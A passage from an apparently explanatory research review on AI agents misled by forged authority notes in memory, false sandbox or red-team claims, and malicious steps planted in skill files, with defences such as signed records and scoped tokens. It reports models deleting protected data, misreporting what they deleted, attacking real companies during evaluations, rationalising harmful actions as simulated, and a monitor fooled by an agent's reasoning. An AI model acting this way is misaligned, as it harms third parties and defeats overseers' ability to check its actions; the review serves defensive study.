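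The table gives the share of trials in which the model deleted the directory. Leong ran at least 150 trials per condition between June and August 2026.

| Model | Order without the claim of authority | Order with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 36% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Eight Anthropic models | 0% | 0% |

Of the 45 models with usable results, 18 deleted in at least 98% of the trials with the forged heading, and 22 never did. Newer models tended to resist the forged heading better than older ones from the same company. The size of the heading's effect also varied. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted despite the preservation policy in most trials even without the heading, so the heading raised its deletion rate by only 38 percentage points.

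The corrected version still reports that Anthropic's models never complied with an explicit forged claim, in more than 2,400 trials on models from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 and Fable 5. But a differently constructed note led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to delete in 69.3% of trials. Anthropic's models also scored zero in a related test on longer conversations, but Leong could not tell whether they had rejected the false authority or were just reluctant to use the tool.

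### What counts as a deletion

The main test used a single forged notice. To see whether the results held for other wordings, Leong wrote 50 varied notices and gave each one to 29 models ten times, again with a permissive system prompt. The average deletion rate was 1.21%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which calls to the deletion tool counted.

| What counts as a deletion | Average of 29 models | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
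|---|---|---|---|
| A call that names the protected directory | 1.21% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| A call that would delete the protected directory, including by deleting a folder that contains it | 12.9% | 41.4% | 80.0% |
| Any call to the deletion tool | 20.2% | 75.8% | 89.8% |

The original notice named the directory to delete, but none of the 50 new ones did, so the model had to choose one. It usually chose the whole workspace, which contained the protected project. Under the first rule, that choice counted as leaving the project alone.

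The second rule best matches what the preservation policy was meant to prevent, since deleting a folder destroys everything inside it. But Leong chose this rule after seeing the data, while the first was fixed in advance. Under the second rule, a call that names no directory also counts as a call on the whole workspace, and such calls account for 1.7 percentage points of the 12.9%. Without them, the rate is 11.2%, still about nine times the original figure.

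The models' reports would not have reliably alerted a user. Two language models judged the replies in 1,647 trials where the agent had tried to delete a folder containing the project. In 62% of those trials, the agent reported a deletion but also stated or implied that the protected directory was safe.

### Permissive and restrictive system prompts

Leong then tested 15 models with a restrictive system prompt that gave the agent read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. GPT-5.1 wrote 50 new forged notices, and Leong ran them without inspecting them, to avoid selecting notices that suited a conclusion. The models deleted something in 132 of 7,500 trials (1.76%). GPT-4.1-mini accounted for 120 of those trials, and twelve models never deleted anything.

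This figure is close to the 1.21% from the permissive test but defined differently. In the restrictive test, the tool could delete only the protected directory, so every call counted. The second and third rules in the table therefore give fairer comparisons, and under both, the rate was much lower in the restrictive test.

The system prompt may not fully explain the result, because the notices and the set of models had changed too. A smaller experiment on five models varied the prompt and the notices separately, with 200 trials per combination. With the original notice, o4-mini deleted in 96% of trials under the permissive prompt and 40.5% under the restrictive one. With new notices, it never deleted under either prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the restrictive prompt reduced deletions from 24% to zero with the original notice, and from 7% to zero with new ones. The other three models rarely or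 never deleted in any condition, so their results don't show which change mattered more. The user's request changed along with the system prompt, so even these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prohibition.

Which model wrote the notices also mattered. When Claude Sonnet 5 wrote them instead of GPT-5.1, the same 15 models deleted in only 5 of 7,500 trials, though the structure of the conversation also differed.

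A low rate can also result from how a test ends. In the 1.76% test, the conversation stopped at the memory tool's output, with no further user message. Leong found that Llama 3.3 70B, in a similarly built conversation, made no deletion call in 100 trials even when the deletion was authorised. When Leong added a user message telling it to proceed, it made the call in all 50 trials. Without an authorised request for comparison, researchers could mistake this waiting for resistance to the forged notice.

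Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) provide independent evidence in *Mind the GAP* that system prompts matter. In February 2026, they gave six models tools for handling sensitive records, such as patient data, and sent them requests that the models should have refused. Some requests used jailbreaks and others were direct. One version of the system prompt added instructions to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool. This raised the share of runs without a forbidden call for all six models, including from 31% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 80% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

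Claude's lead over the others came mostly from avoiding tools. With the ordinary system prompt, it made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time. That comparison is somewhat harsh, because any data-retrieval call counted as forbidden in four of the six subject areas. But it suggests that the 80% reflects how rarely Claude used its tools more than how well it chose between permitted and forbidden actions.

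### Whether authority was the cause

The test of the original notice is good evidence that authority can matter, because the comparison condition kept the order and removed only the heading. On GPT-4.1-mini, the deletion rate was 0% without the heading and 100% with it. The test of 50 notices can't support the same conclusion. Its comparison condition contained no deletion order, so the difference combines the effects of the order and the authority.

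A later test showed that a claim of authority was often unnecessary. In October 2026, Leong gave ten models a memory with no preservation policy and a system prompt that did not forbid deletion. In one condition, the memory held a forged notice, and in another, a casual request from a colleague who claimed no special role and said the directory contained only old scratch files. The table gives the number of deletions in 150 trials.

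| Model | Forged notice | Casual request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 150 | 150 |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 150 | 150 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 | 150 |
| o3 | 21 | 132 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 71 |

All ten models carried out the casual request in at least some trials, and six did so far more often than they obeyed the forged notice. For those six, the claim of authority may have made the order look suspicious. The comparison isn't exact, because the casual request gave a harmless reason and Leong tested it three days later. Carrying out the casual request was also not clearly wrong, since nothing in the instructions prohibited it.

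GPT-4.1-mini's results are even harder to attribute to authority, because it called the deletion tool in 84 of 150 trials when the memory contained only a routine maintenance note with no request in it. GPT-4.1-nano did so in 79, and the other eight models never did.

Another experiment more cleanly separated the effect of claimed authority from the effect of a stated reason. The system prompt prohibited deletion, the user requested a deletion anyway, and only the note in the agent's memory varied. The models carried out the deletion in 53 of 150 trials when the note contained a claim that the agent had temporarily been given greater permissions. They never did so when a note of the same length contained an operational reason instead. But GPT-4.1-mini made 50 of the 53 deletions, GPT-5.1 made the other three, and GPT-5.5 made none.

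One possible explanation for these results is that a claim of authority matters mainly when the agent has a rule to override. The original test had a preservation policy and the cleaner experiment had a prohibition, and in both the false claim increased deletions on some models. Without such a rule, an ordinary request was enough to cause deletions. This explanation remains a hypothesis because Leong did not design the experiments to test it, and they differ in other ways. It suggests that a high deletion rate under a permissive prompt is weak evidence of deference to authority unless the same test includes a plain request for comparison.

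### The withdrawn claim about recognising forgeries

Leong had told the models to look for fabricated claims of authority in their context before acting. The first version of the study reported that GPT-4.1-mini appeared to detect the forgery in 98.7% of trials but still deleted the files in 99.3%.

The detection score came from a search for ten phrases, including "fabricat" and "social engineer". Leong's instruction had used both, and the model repeated them when reporting no problem, so a reply that there was "no indication" of a fabricated claim counted as a detection.

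Leong repeated the experiment in October and kept the full replies. GPT-4.1-mini again deleted in all 150 trials, and the phrase search again reported a detection in all 150. Two language models then judged the replies without seeing the search results, and only one of them flagged any reply as treating the claim as fabricated. GPT-4.1-mini had examined the notice, found it plausible and followed it.

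In a larger run with ten models and new notices, models did sometimes express doubt and then delete the files, but only in 25 of 509 deletions. There were only 12 distinct texts among those 25 replies. Models that expressed doubt usually did not delete the files. In the October repeat, asking the models to check for forgeries stopped five of the ten from deleting at all, including GPT-5.5, which had deleted in every trial without that instruction. The two Claude models never deleted, with or without the instruction.

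GPT-4.1-mini's behavior depended heavily on the exact instruction. With one version, it expressed doubt in 141 of 150 trials and carried out the deletion in 6. With a longer version that ended by telling it to continue with the user's request, it never expressed doubt and always carried out the deletion.

Expressed doubt is also poor evidence that a model can tell a forgery from a genuine note. When asked to look for fabricated claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6 expressed suspicion about a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials, so its perfect score on forged notices doesn't show that it could tell them from genuine ones. A test of recognition needs harmless notes as a control and the full text of the replies. Leong had kept only the first few hundred characters of each reply, so correcting the old scores required rerunning the experiment.

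A model's words and actions can still disagree, despite the withdrawal. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 runs in which a model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final reply, even with the added safety instructions. Some of these models may have retrieved the data and then declined to share it. The researchers also report that Claude identified the attack in its reasoning in 87% of its unsafe runs, but this figure comes from a keyword classifier whose error rate is unknown, so the classifier could have the same weakness as Leong's phrase search.

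Leong's other results need caution too. Leong is the sole author, and no one else has replicated the work. Leong's own scripts and AI agents checked the numbers, but the prompts, code and logs are not public. Records for some older results are missing, including those for o3 in the main test. The corrected version also retracts a statement that Leong had notified the companies before publication.

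Leong accessed the commercial models through an institutional gateway and could not confirm which model answered under each name. In one condition, GPT-4.1 carried out the deletion in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the service and in 1 of 126 on another. All the tasks were benign stand-ins, mainly deleting files, which agents are often supposed to do, so the rates may not apply to requests that safety training teaches models to refuse.

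### Checking records and actions outside the model

Leong also built safeguards that don't depend on the model spotting a forgery. The first checks each record before it enters the model's context. A program with permission to write to memory attaches a code calculated from the record's contents and a secret key, a standard method called HMAC. Software outside the model recalculates the code and rejects the record if the codes don't match. Without the key, an attacker can't produce a valid code for a new or altered record. The software also rejects records that are too old or that it has already accepted.

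Leong tested this with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The check rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records. This shows that the software worked as designed, but it doesn't measure how well the software would withstand an attacker who looks for mistakes in it or steals the key.

A second safeguard checks actions. The host issues a token that allows one kind of action, such as deletion, within one directory and for a limited time. The model never sees the token. When it calls the deletion tool, the host compares the location in the call with the one the token allows. The host blocked all 83 of the models' attempts to delete something outside the permitted directory. It also blocked all 123 attempts in trials where an intermediary's note asked for a deletion and the host had issued no token.

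Neither safeguard can establish whether the owner wants a permitted action. Suppose the library's returns program saves borrowers' comments to the agent's memory and signs each record. If a borrower writes a comment asking the agent to delete old reservations, the record will have a valid signature because the returns program wrote it, but the signature doesn't show that the library wants the reservations deleted. If the agent also has a token to manage reservations, the host will allow the deletion.

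Leong tested this situation with a signed note from a legitimate intermediary that asked for a deletion within the token's scope. The models deleted the files in 31 of 42 trials. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in all 14 of their trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 3 of 14. Claude's count rose to 8 when Leong allowed longer replies, so part of its apparent resistance came from reaching the length limit. The token limited the damage to one directory but could not prevent the deletion.

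The safeguards let most legitimate work through. The agents made at least one permitted deletion on 120 of 150 legitimate requests, and on 144 with longer replies. This is a generous measure of success, because an agent that deleted one file and left the rest of the job unfinished would still count.

Cartagena and Teixeira found no detectable difference in how often models attempted forbidden calls, whether or not outside software blocked them. Blocking still reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The host therefore has to check every call, since a model may well try again after being blocked.

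### False permissions without an attacker

A valid signature also doesn't protect against a false record that the agent itself writes. In February 2026, an email agent lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting when its software condensed its context. It then deleted more than two hundred messages that the owner had asked it only to review. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) cite this incident in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* and test how often ordinary record-keeping produces false permissions.

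One model read a company's messages and maintained a memory of who could do what. A second model acted on requests using only that memory. In one case, a manager allowed a buyer to order lunches and coffee, then limited the permission to lunches. A later business record, which had no power to change permissions, listed the supplier under both lunches and reception refreshments. The first model added refreshments to the buyer's permissions, and the second placed an order the manager had not allowed.

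The second model carried out an average of 0.8% of unauthorised requests when the first model wrote structured records from the full history all at once, and 27.7% when the first model updated those records in stages. If the memory wrongly listed an action as permitted, the second model performed it in 99.0% of trials, compared with 1 of 390 trials after the researchers corrected the memory. Leong's signature check would probably have accepted the false records, because the agent's own memory program would have signed them.

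The agent's activity log caused similar mistakes. When Cerruti and colleagues fed lines from the log back into the memory process, the models created 171 permission records with no other source, compared with 4 in a control.

Memory software can also keep permissions that someone has withdrawn. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) reports that Graphiti, a memory system for agents, marks a revoked record with a date but still returns it by default. The agent then has to notice that the permission is no longer valid.

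Stricter rules for the memory can block legitimate work. Cerruti and colleagues tried keeping a permission only if every source cited for it had the power to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the agent carried out only 53.2% of legitimate requests, down from 93.1%. Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every three batches of messages reduced unauthorised actions to 4.3% without reducing legitimate ones on average, though the model had to read up to three times as much text.

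Even then, the protection could disappear quickly. In one purchasing test, the rate of unauthorised actions was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. A tool that checks the current permission in the company's own system before each action would avoid relying on the agent's memory.

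## Claims that the agent is in a sandbox or a security test

An agent can check every permission correctly and still do damage if it is wrong about which system it is working on. Suppose someone asks the library's agent to delete all reservations and falsely says the agent is connected to a practice copy of the database. If the agent believes this, it may cancel every borrower's reservations.

An agent told that it is in a sandbox or a security test can look for evidence in its environment, which it can't do when a borrower claims to be the head librarian. It can check the date, the network and the names in the database. But a good sandbox looks like the real system, so these checks may not settle the question.

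### Agents that refuse after acting

*LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) tested how such claims affect agents that control a real operating system. A later revision added a second agent platform. The benchmark starts with 117 dangerous instructions, such as stopping a computer's security log, deleting its login keys or sending an access key to an outside address. It also presents each instruction in six kinds of false context, for 819 test cases in total.

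In the main test, each of six models ran OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers or a company's network. GPT-4o played the user and said yes if the agent asked whether the user was sure. Software recorded the state of the computer before and after each conversation, then restored the original state for the next case. One judge assessed the agent's final reply, and another assessed what had changed on the computer.

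The table gives the results for the 117 instructions without any false context, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Carried out the instruction | Carried it out, but the reply counted as a refusal | Reported success, but nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.1% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
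| Qwen3.6-Plus | 55.8% | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 3.2% | 4.9% |

These rates are high partly because some of the instructions could be ordinary maintenance. A computer's owner may have good reasons to stop a logging service, for example. Zhang and colleagues count every instruction as harmful and didn't test whether the agents treated an authorised administrator differently. But sending access keys to a stranger isn't ordinary maintenance, and the models complied especially often with instructions to send data out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70% of trials and GPT-5.3-Codex in 97%, although only ten of the instructions were of this type.

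The third column is the reason for judging words and actions separately. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 emailed a configuration file containing access keys to an outside address, then replied that it wouldn't "execute requests like this again". The word "again" suggests that the model recognised its mistake too late, not that it was hiding anything. A test that checked only the final reply would have counted this as a safe refusal.

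The measure of physical change is imperfect too. It misses some attempts to comply, so the second column probably understates willingness. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to stop a security service, failed because it lacked permission, and told the user which setting to change, but that trial counted as a complete failure of the attack. GPT-5.3-Codex ran both commands in another instruction, but the service it had stopped was running again when the software checked, so the trial counted as a false report of success.

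### The same claim in a message and in a skill file

Two of the six false contexts were claims in the user's message, one that the agent was in a red-team exercise (a practice attack by a security team) and one that it was in a debugging session. Two others came in skill files, which contain procedures an agent loads for a kind of task. One skill file described a test environment, and the other gave the agent greater privileges. The last two contexts hid the instruction itself in a local file or on a web page.

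The main test used these framings only on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The red-team and debugging claims moderately raised DeepSeek-V3.2's compliance rate but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The skill files raised both models' rates. Instructions in files and web pages did too, but only slightly for Claude.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on Hermes Agent, a different platform, with these results:

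| Framing on Hermes Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 46.7% |
| Red-team exercise, in the message | 84.1% | 0.6% |
| Debugging session, in the message | 79.5% | 1.7% |
| Test environment, in a skill file | 83.5% | 64.7% |
| Greater privileges, in a skill file | 82.1% | 64.1% |
| Instruction in a local file | 80.3% | 36.5% |
| Instruction on a web page | 83.2% | 30.8% |

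Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out only about 2 of 351 instructions when the user's message mentioned a red-team exercise, but nearly two-thirds of them when a skill file described a test environment. The two texts differed in content as well as location, so this gap doesn't show that the model believes skill files and distrusts users. A skill file about privileges worked just as well as the one about testing, so the claim of a test may have added little to the effect of a skill file that told the agent to go ahead.

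The researchers suggest that Claude takes mentions of red-teaming as a warning sign, while DeepSeek-V3.2 takes them as a legitimate reason. Claude may instead have recognised the stock style of a jailbreak, and would have accepted a subtler version of the same claim. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each framing used one fixed template. The second is plausible because, in Franco's results on other Claude models, fixed templates almost never worked but tailored rewording sometimes did. The test also doesn't show how Claude would treat a real security team that used similar words.

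Files and web pages gave less consistent results than skill files. On Hermes they lowered Claude's success rate, so the conclusion in *LITMUS* that indirect attacks work better than direct ones holds on both platforms only for skill files. Even without any framing, success rates differed by platform. GPT-5.3-Codex's rate fell from 58.1% on OpenClaw to 34.5% on Hermes, while Qwen3.6-Plus's rose from 55.8% to 76.1%. A success rate from this kind of test therefore applies to the model and its host software together.

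The researchers gave the OpenClaw agents a simple defence, a skill file that required them to state the concrete effect of an action before taking it and to refuse if the effect was harmful. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell from 71.5% to 18.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 40.6% to 10.0%. Neither model sent any data out. However, the researchers tested this defence only on the plain instructions. An agent that believes it is in a sandbox could state the effect correctly and still conclude that it harms nobody. The test also included no legitimate requests, so we don't know how much useful work the defence would block.

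### The 2025 espionage campaign

Attackers have used a claim of security testing in a real operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company's Threat Intelligence team identified and disrupted a campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers got around Claude's safety features by falsely presenting the work as defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm.

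The campaign targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Qasim (2025) reports that the attackers breached a small number of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group (SecureWorld, *Anthropic*, 2025) and estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work.

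There is reason to be careful with that estimate, because it is Anthropic's own and depends on how one divides an operation into actions. A person who picks the targets and approves the important steps might perform a tenth of the actions and still make most of the decisions that matter. Only a small number of the roughly 30 attempts led to breaches, which also suggests that the automation was far from reliable.

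The attackers made a false claim and Claude did the work, but nobody has reported how Claude would have responded to the same requests without the claim. This is the main gap in the evidence on why jailbreaks work. *LITMUS* included that comparison, but its red-team template was fixed, while real attackers can reword a claim until it works. Claude Sonnet 4.6's near-total refusal of the template is therefore not strong evidence that this approach has stopped working.

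The claim is also hard to train against because it is often true. Companies pay security firms to attack their systems, and the requests those firms make look like an intruder's. The client's permission distinguishes the two, but it exists outside the conversation.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during security tests. In most of these cases, the testers had incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access. None of the cases involved an attacker lying to the models.

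Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reviews 141,006 test runs. The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The models ran without the usual classifiers but had been through their normal safety training.

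The review found three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language. Fifteen outside systems ran it before PyPI removed it about an hour later.
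- An internal research model lost contact with its target, broke into another company's application, and stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which it had missed in its first search. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command for giving up didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it attacked a third party's machine.

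Other companies' models had similar accidents in Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta confirmed an incident to Fortune (2026) that week, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter. In a statement quoted in The News, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Irregular replied that this was the same fault Anthropic had already disclosed. Willison quotes a press report of three such intrusions by a Google model in May. Google says the model stopped each time after working out that the systems belonged to a real company.

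The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

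Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind. AISI says it can't yet be certain how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some commentators found none of this surprising, since a model given a hacking task can be expected to hack. This objection is partly convincing for the exercises built by Irregular, because Anthropic's prompts didn't limit where Claude could look for the hidden information. It is less convincing for AISI's test because, according to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits,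 though it didn't explain how they could use the open internet.

A false belief about the environment can't explain every case either. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that attacking the outside service was "arguably unauthorized", but by the end of the same passage the agent had returned to its goal.

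### What the models believed

Anthropic at first attributed its three incidents mainly to a mistaken belief. The prompt said there was no internet access, so Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise. By that explanation, the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

Anthropic revises this in a longer assessment. The company acknowledges that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote, and describes the models' reasoning as biased towards continuing the task.

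The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the registry was real, and that this would not be acceptable. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The date was correct, but the model took it as a sign of staging. Anthropic's researchers later showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs from the run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be probable signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly identified such signs only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

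The researchers then reran parts of the incidents after editing what the models had seen or written. The table shows how often a model continued towards the real target. The measures differ between models, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Edit | Original version | Edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was an established business | 69% | 67% |
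| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the target's system that access was not permitted | 69% | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | 69% | 0% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real | 94.5% | 0% |
| Research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that it was simulated | 94.5% | 100% |
| Mythos 5 | Added technical signs that the internet was real | about 45% | about 45% |

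The research model's beliefs about its situation clearly affected its behaviour, although putting a conclusion directly into a model's reasoning is a much stronger intervention than changing the evidence. In the incident itself, the model stopped on its own when it recognised a real company, but the original figure is less reassuring, because the model did this within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

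When the researchers paused the run and asked, Opus 4.7 answered 89% of the time that its target was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to be there. Its mistake was about permission, so evidence that it lacked permission made a difference, while more evidence that the target was real did not.

Mythos 5 is the most worrying case. With the added signs, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it carried on just as often. It abandoned its original route to publishing the package only when the tool output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of reruns. Its claim that it was only in a simulation looks more like a justification for continuing than the reason it continued.

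These experiments have limits. The reruns start partway through an attack, so a model may just be continuing what the transcript shows it doing. Another model simulated the tools' replies in the longer reruns, and language models graded most of the results. Anthropic's attempts to read beliefs from the model's internal activations gave only weak support for the same conclusion.

The model's stated belief that it was in a sandbox also misled a second model, so no attacker had to make that claim. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, which reads an agent's reasoning along with its actions, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the agent's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

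### When believing in a test makes a model safer

Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment put models in fictional workplaces where they had a motive to act against their employer. A model misbehaved less when its output stated that it was being tested. The 2026 results seem to show the reverse. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic built with no solution within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%. In every harmful run, the model's output had described the situation as fake in some way.

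These results may differ because a model can interpret "this is a test" in two ways. It may refuse if it thinks the test is of its conduct, since misbehaving would mean failing, but comply if it thinks the test is an exercise in breaking into practice machines, where breaking in means passing and hurts nobody. The same distinction might explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused nearly everything when a user mentioned red-teaming but accepted a test environment described in a skill file. No experiment has tested this explanation directly.

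Both comparisons also rely on what models said unprompted. The researchers didn't assign some models to believe they were in a test and others not to, so the belief may not have caused the behaviour. A model already set on an action may find reasons to call the situation fake, as Mythos 5 seems to have done. In the simulated exercise, the models were right that the situation was fake, which makes their harmful actions harder to interpret. Anthropic says it doesn't know how far these rates apply to real systems.

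Either effect can distort a safety test. A model will look safer than it is in use if it behaves well because it suspects its conduct is being tested, and more dangerous if it attacks because it has correctly recognised a simulation. The attack does indicate real danger if the model also mistakes real systems for simulations, as Mythos 5 did.

Clearer instructions help to some extent. Anthropic thought Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had explained which systems were in scope. But the AISI agents had a list of permitted networks and went beyond it. Instructions also seem to become less effective as a run goes on. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before an action, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run had lasted more than 1,800 actions.

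Letting the agent give up was more effective, at least for the research model. When the researchers said it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it ended the task in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

The most dependable protection is a network that blocks access to the real systems, whatever the agent believes. AISI is now adding finer internet access controls to its practice networks, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. The library could similarly give its practice agent a login that works only on the practice database, so that the agent couldn't delete a real reservation even if it confused the two databases.

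## Malicious instructions presented as required steps of a task

Suppose the library's style guide for catalogue files includes an instruction to end every file with "Checked by the cataloguing team". The agent should follow it if the head of cataloguing wrote it, but if an outsider slipped it in, the agent will add a false statement to thousands of records. The instruction has the same wording and the same place in the guide in both cases, so the agent would need to know who added it and whether the library approved it.

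The attacker puts the harmful step in a policy, checklist, skill file or shared document that the agent has good reason to consult, so carrying it out looks like doing the job properly. The attacker doesn't have to claim a role or describe a sandbox. The attack is usually a prompt injection, with an honest user as the victim.

### Approved and planted steps in skill files

Skill files are well suited to presenting malicious instructions as required steps. Users often install strangers' skills from public marketplaces, and few people read them closely. At the start of a session, the agent's context contains only each skill's name and a short description. The agent loads the full file when a task seems to need it.

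Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Skill-Inject* that skill files consist entirely of instructions. Training in an instruction hierarchy therefore helps less here, because the agent has to separate bad instructions from good ones.

Their benchmark tests whether agents can use a company's policy to do that. In one case, a skill for making presentations tells the agent to copy each edited file to a backup server. One version of the system prompt says the company has approved such backups, and another prohibits sending files to unapproved destinations. An ideal agent would always make the copy under the first policy and never under the second. The table gives average results for GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini and Claude Opus 4.5. In the last column, the attacker also controlled a sentence in the skill's short description.

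| Policy in the system prompt | Carried out the extra step | With a planted sentence in the description |
|---|---|---|
| Step approved | 43.1% | 50.1% |
| No policy | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Step prohibited | 26.1% | 43.7% |

The agents carried out an approved step less than half the time and a prohibited one about a quarter of the time. With the planted sentence, the gap between approved and prohibited steps shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The host software puts these descriptions in the system prompt, which may be why they had so much influence. Stating that a step was approved also made some models less likely to take it, much as a claim of authority in a stored note sometimes backfired in Leong's tests.

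Other steps in the benchmark were harmful under any policy, such as deleting the whole file system. In single attempts, agents carried out between 8.5% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 68.3% (GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini) of these steps. Attacks of both types worked more often when the skill included an instruction to run a separate script containing the harmful commands. For the ambiguous steps, the attack success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8%, and agents often ran the script without checking it.

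Schmotz and colleagues also asked language models to vet skills before installation. The models approved 88% to 99% of clean skills and caught most of the planted steps. But most models also rejected skills whose extra step the company's policy had approved, so they detected unusual steps without distinguishing the authorised ones.

### A 48-rule policy for terminal agents

In June 2026, Fujinuma, Gangal and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare defences for terminal agents, which run commands and edit files on a computer (*Defenses & Enablers For Skill Injection Attacks on Terminal Based Agents*). They combined 48 planted steps with ordinary user tasks to make 139 test cases. The attacker controlled only the skills, and an attack counted as successful if the agent attempted the planted action.

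They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super in OpenCode, another coding agent.

| Defence | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Nemotron 3 Super |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 52.5% | 12.2% |
| 48-rule security policy | 26.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Warning that names the exact attack | 23.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Filter applied at each reading | 12.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
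| Skills rewritten in advance | 7.2% | 5.0% | 2.9% |

The 48 rules covered every category of attack in the benchmark, and the researchers put the same text in the system prompt for every task. The policy reduced successful attacks on Sonnet 4.5 from 50 to 37, but with 139 cases, some of that modest improvement could be chance. A warning that named the exact attack, which a real defender could not write in advance, still left 32 successes. The agent often took the planted step even with the relevant rule in its context, so the policy's main weakness was probably not a missing rule.

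The last two defences use a second copy of the same model to remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads them. Both worked much better than the policy, though the 12.9% reported for one of the filters is doubtful, because a breakdown elsewhere in the paper lists only ten successful attacks against it, or 7.2%. Sonnet 4.5 completed slightly more of its users' tasks with the filters than without them, while the other two models completed 4 to 7 percentage points fewer.

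Every skill in this test contained a malicious step, so the results don't show how often the filters would remove an approved step. The vetting models in the earlier study often made that mistake, and these filters had even less information. They were given neither the user's task nor the company's rules on what was allowed.

### What made the planted steps more effective

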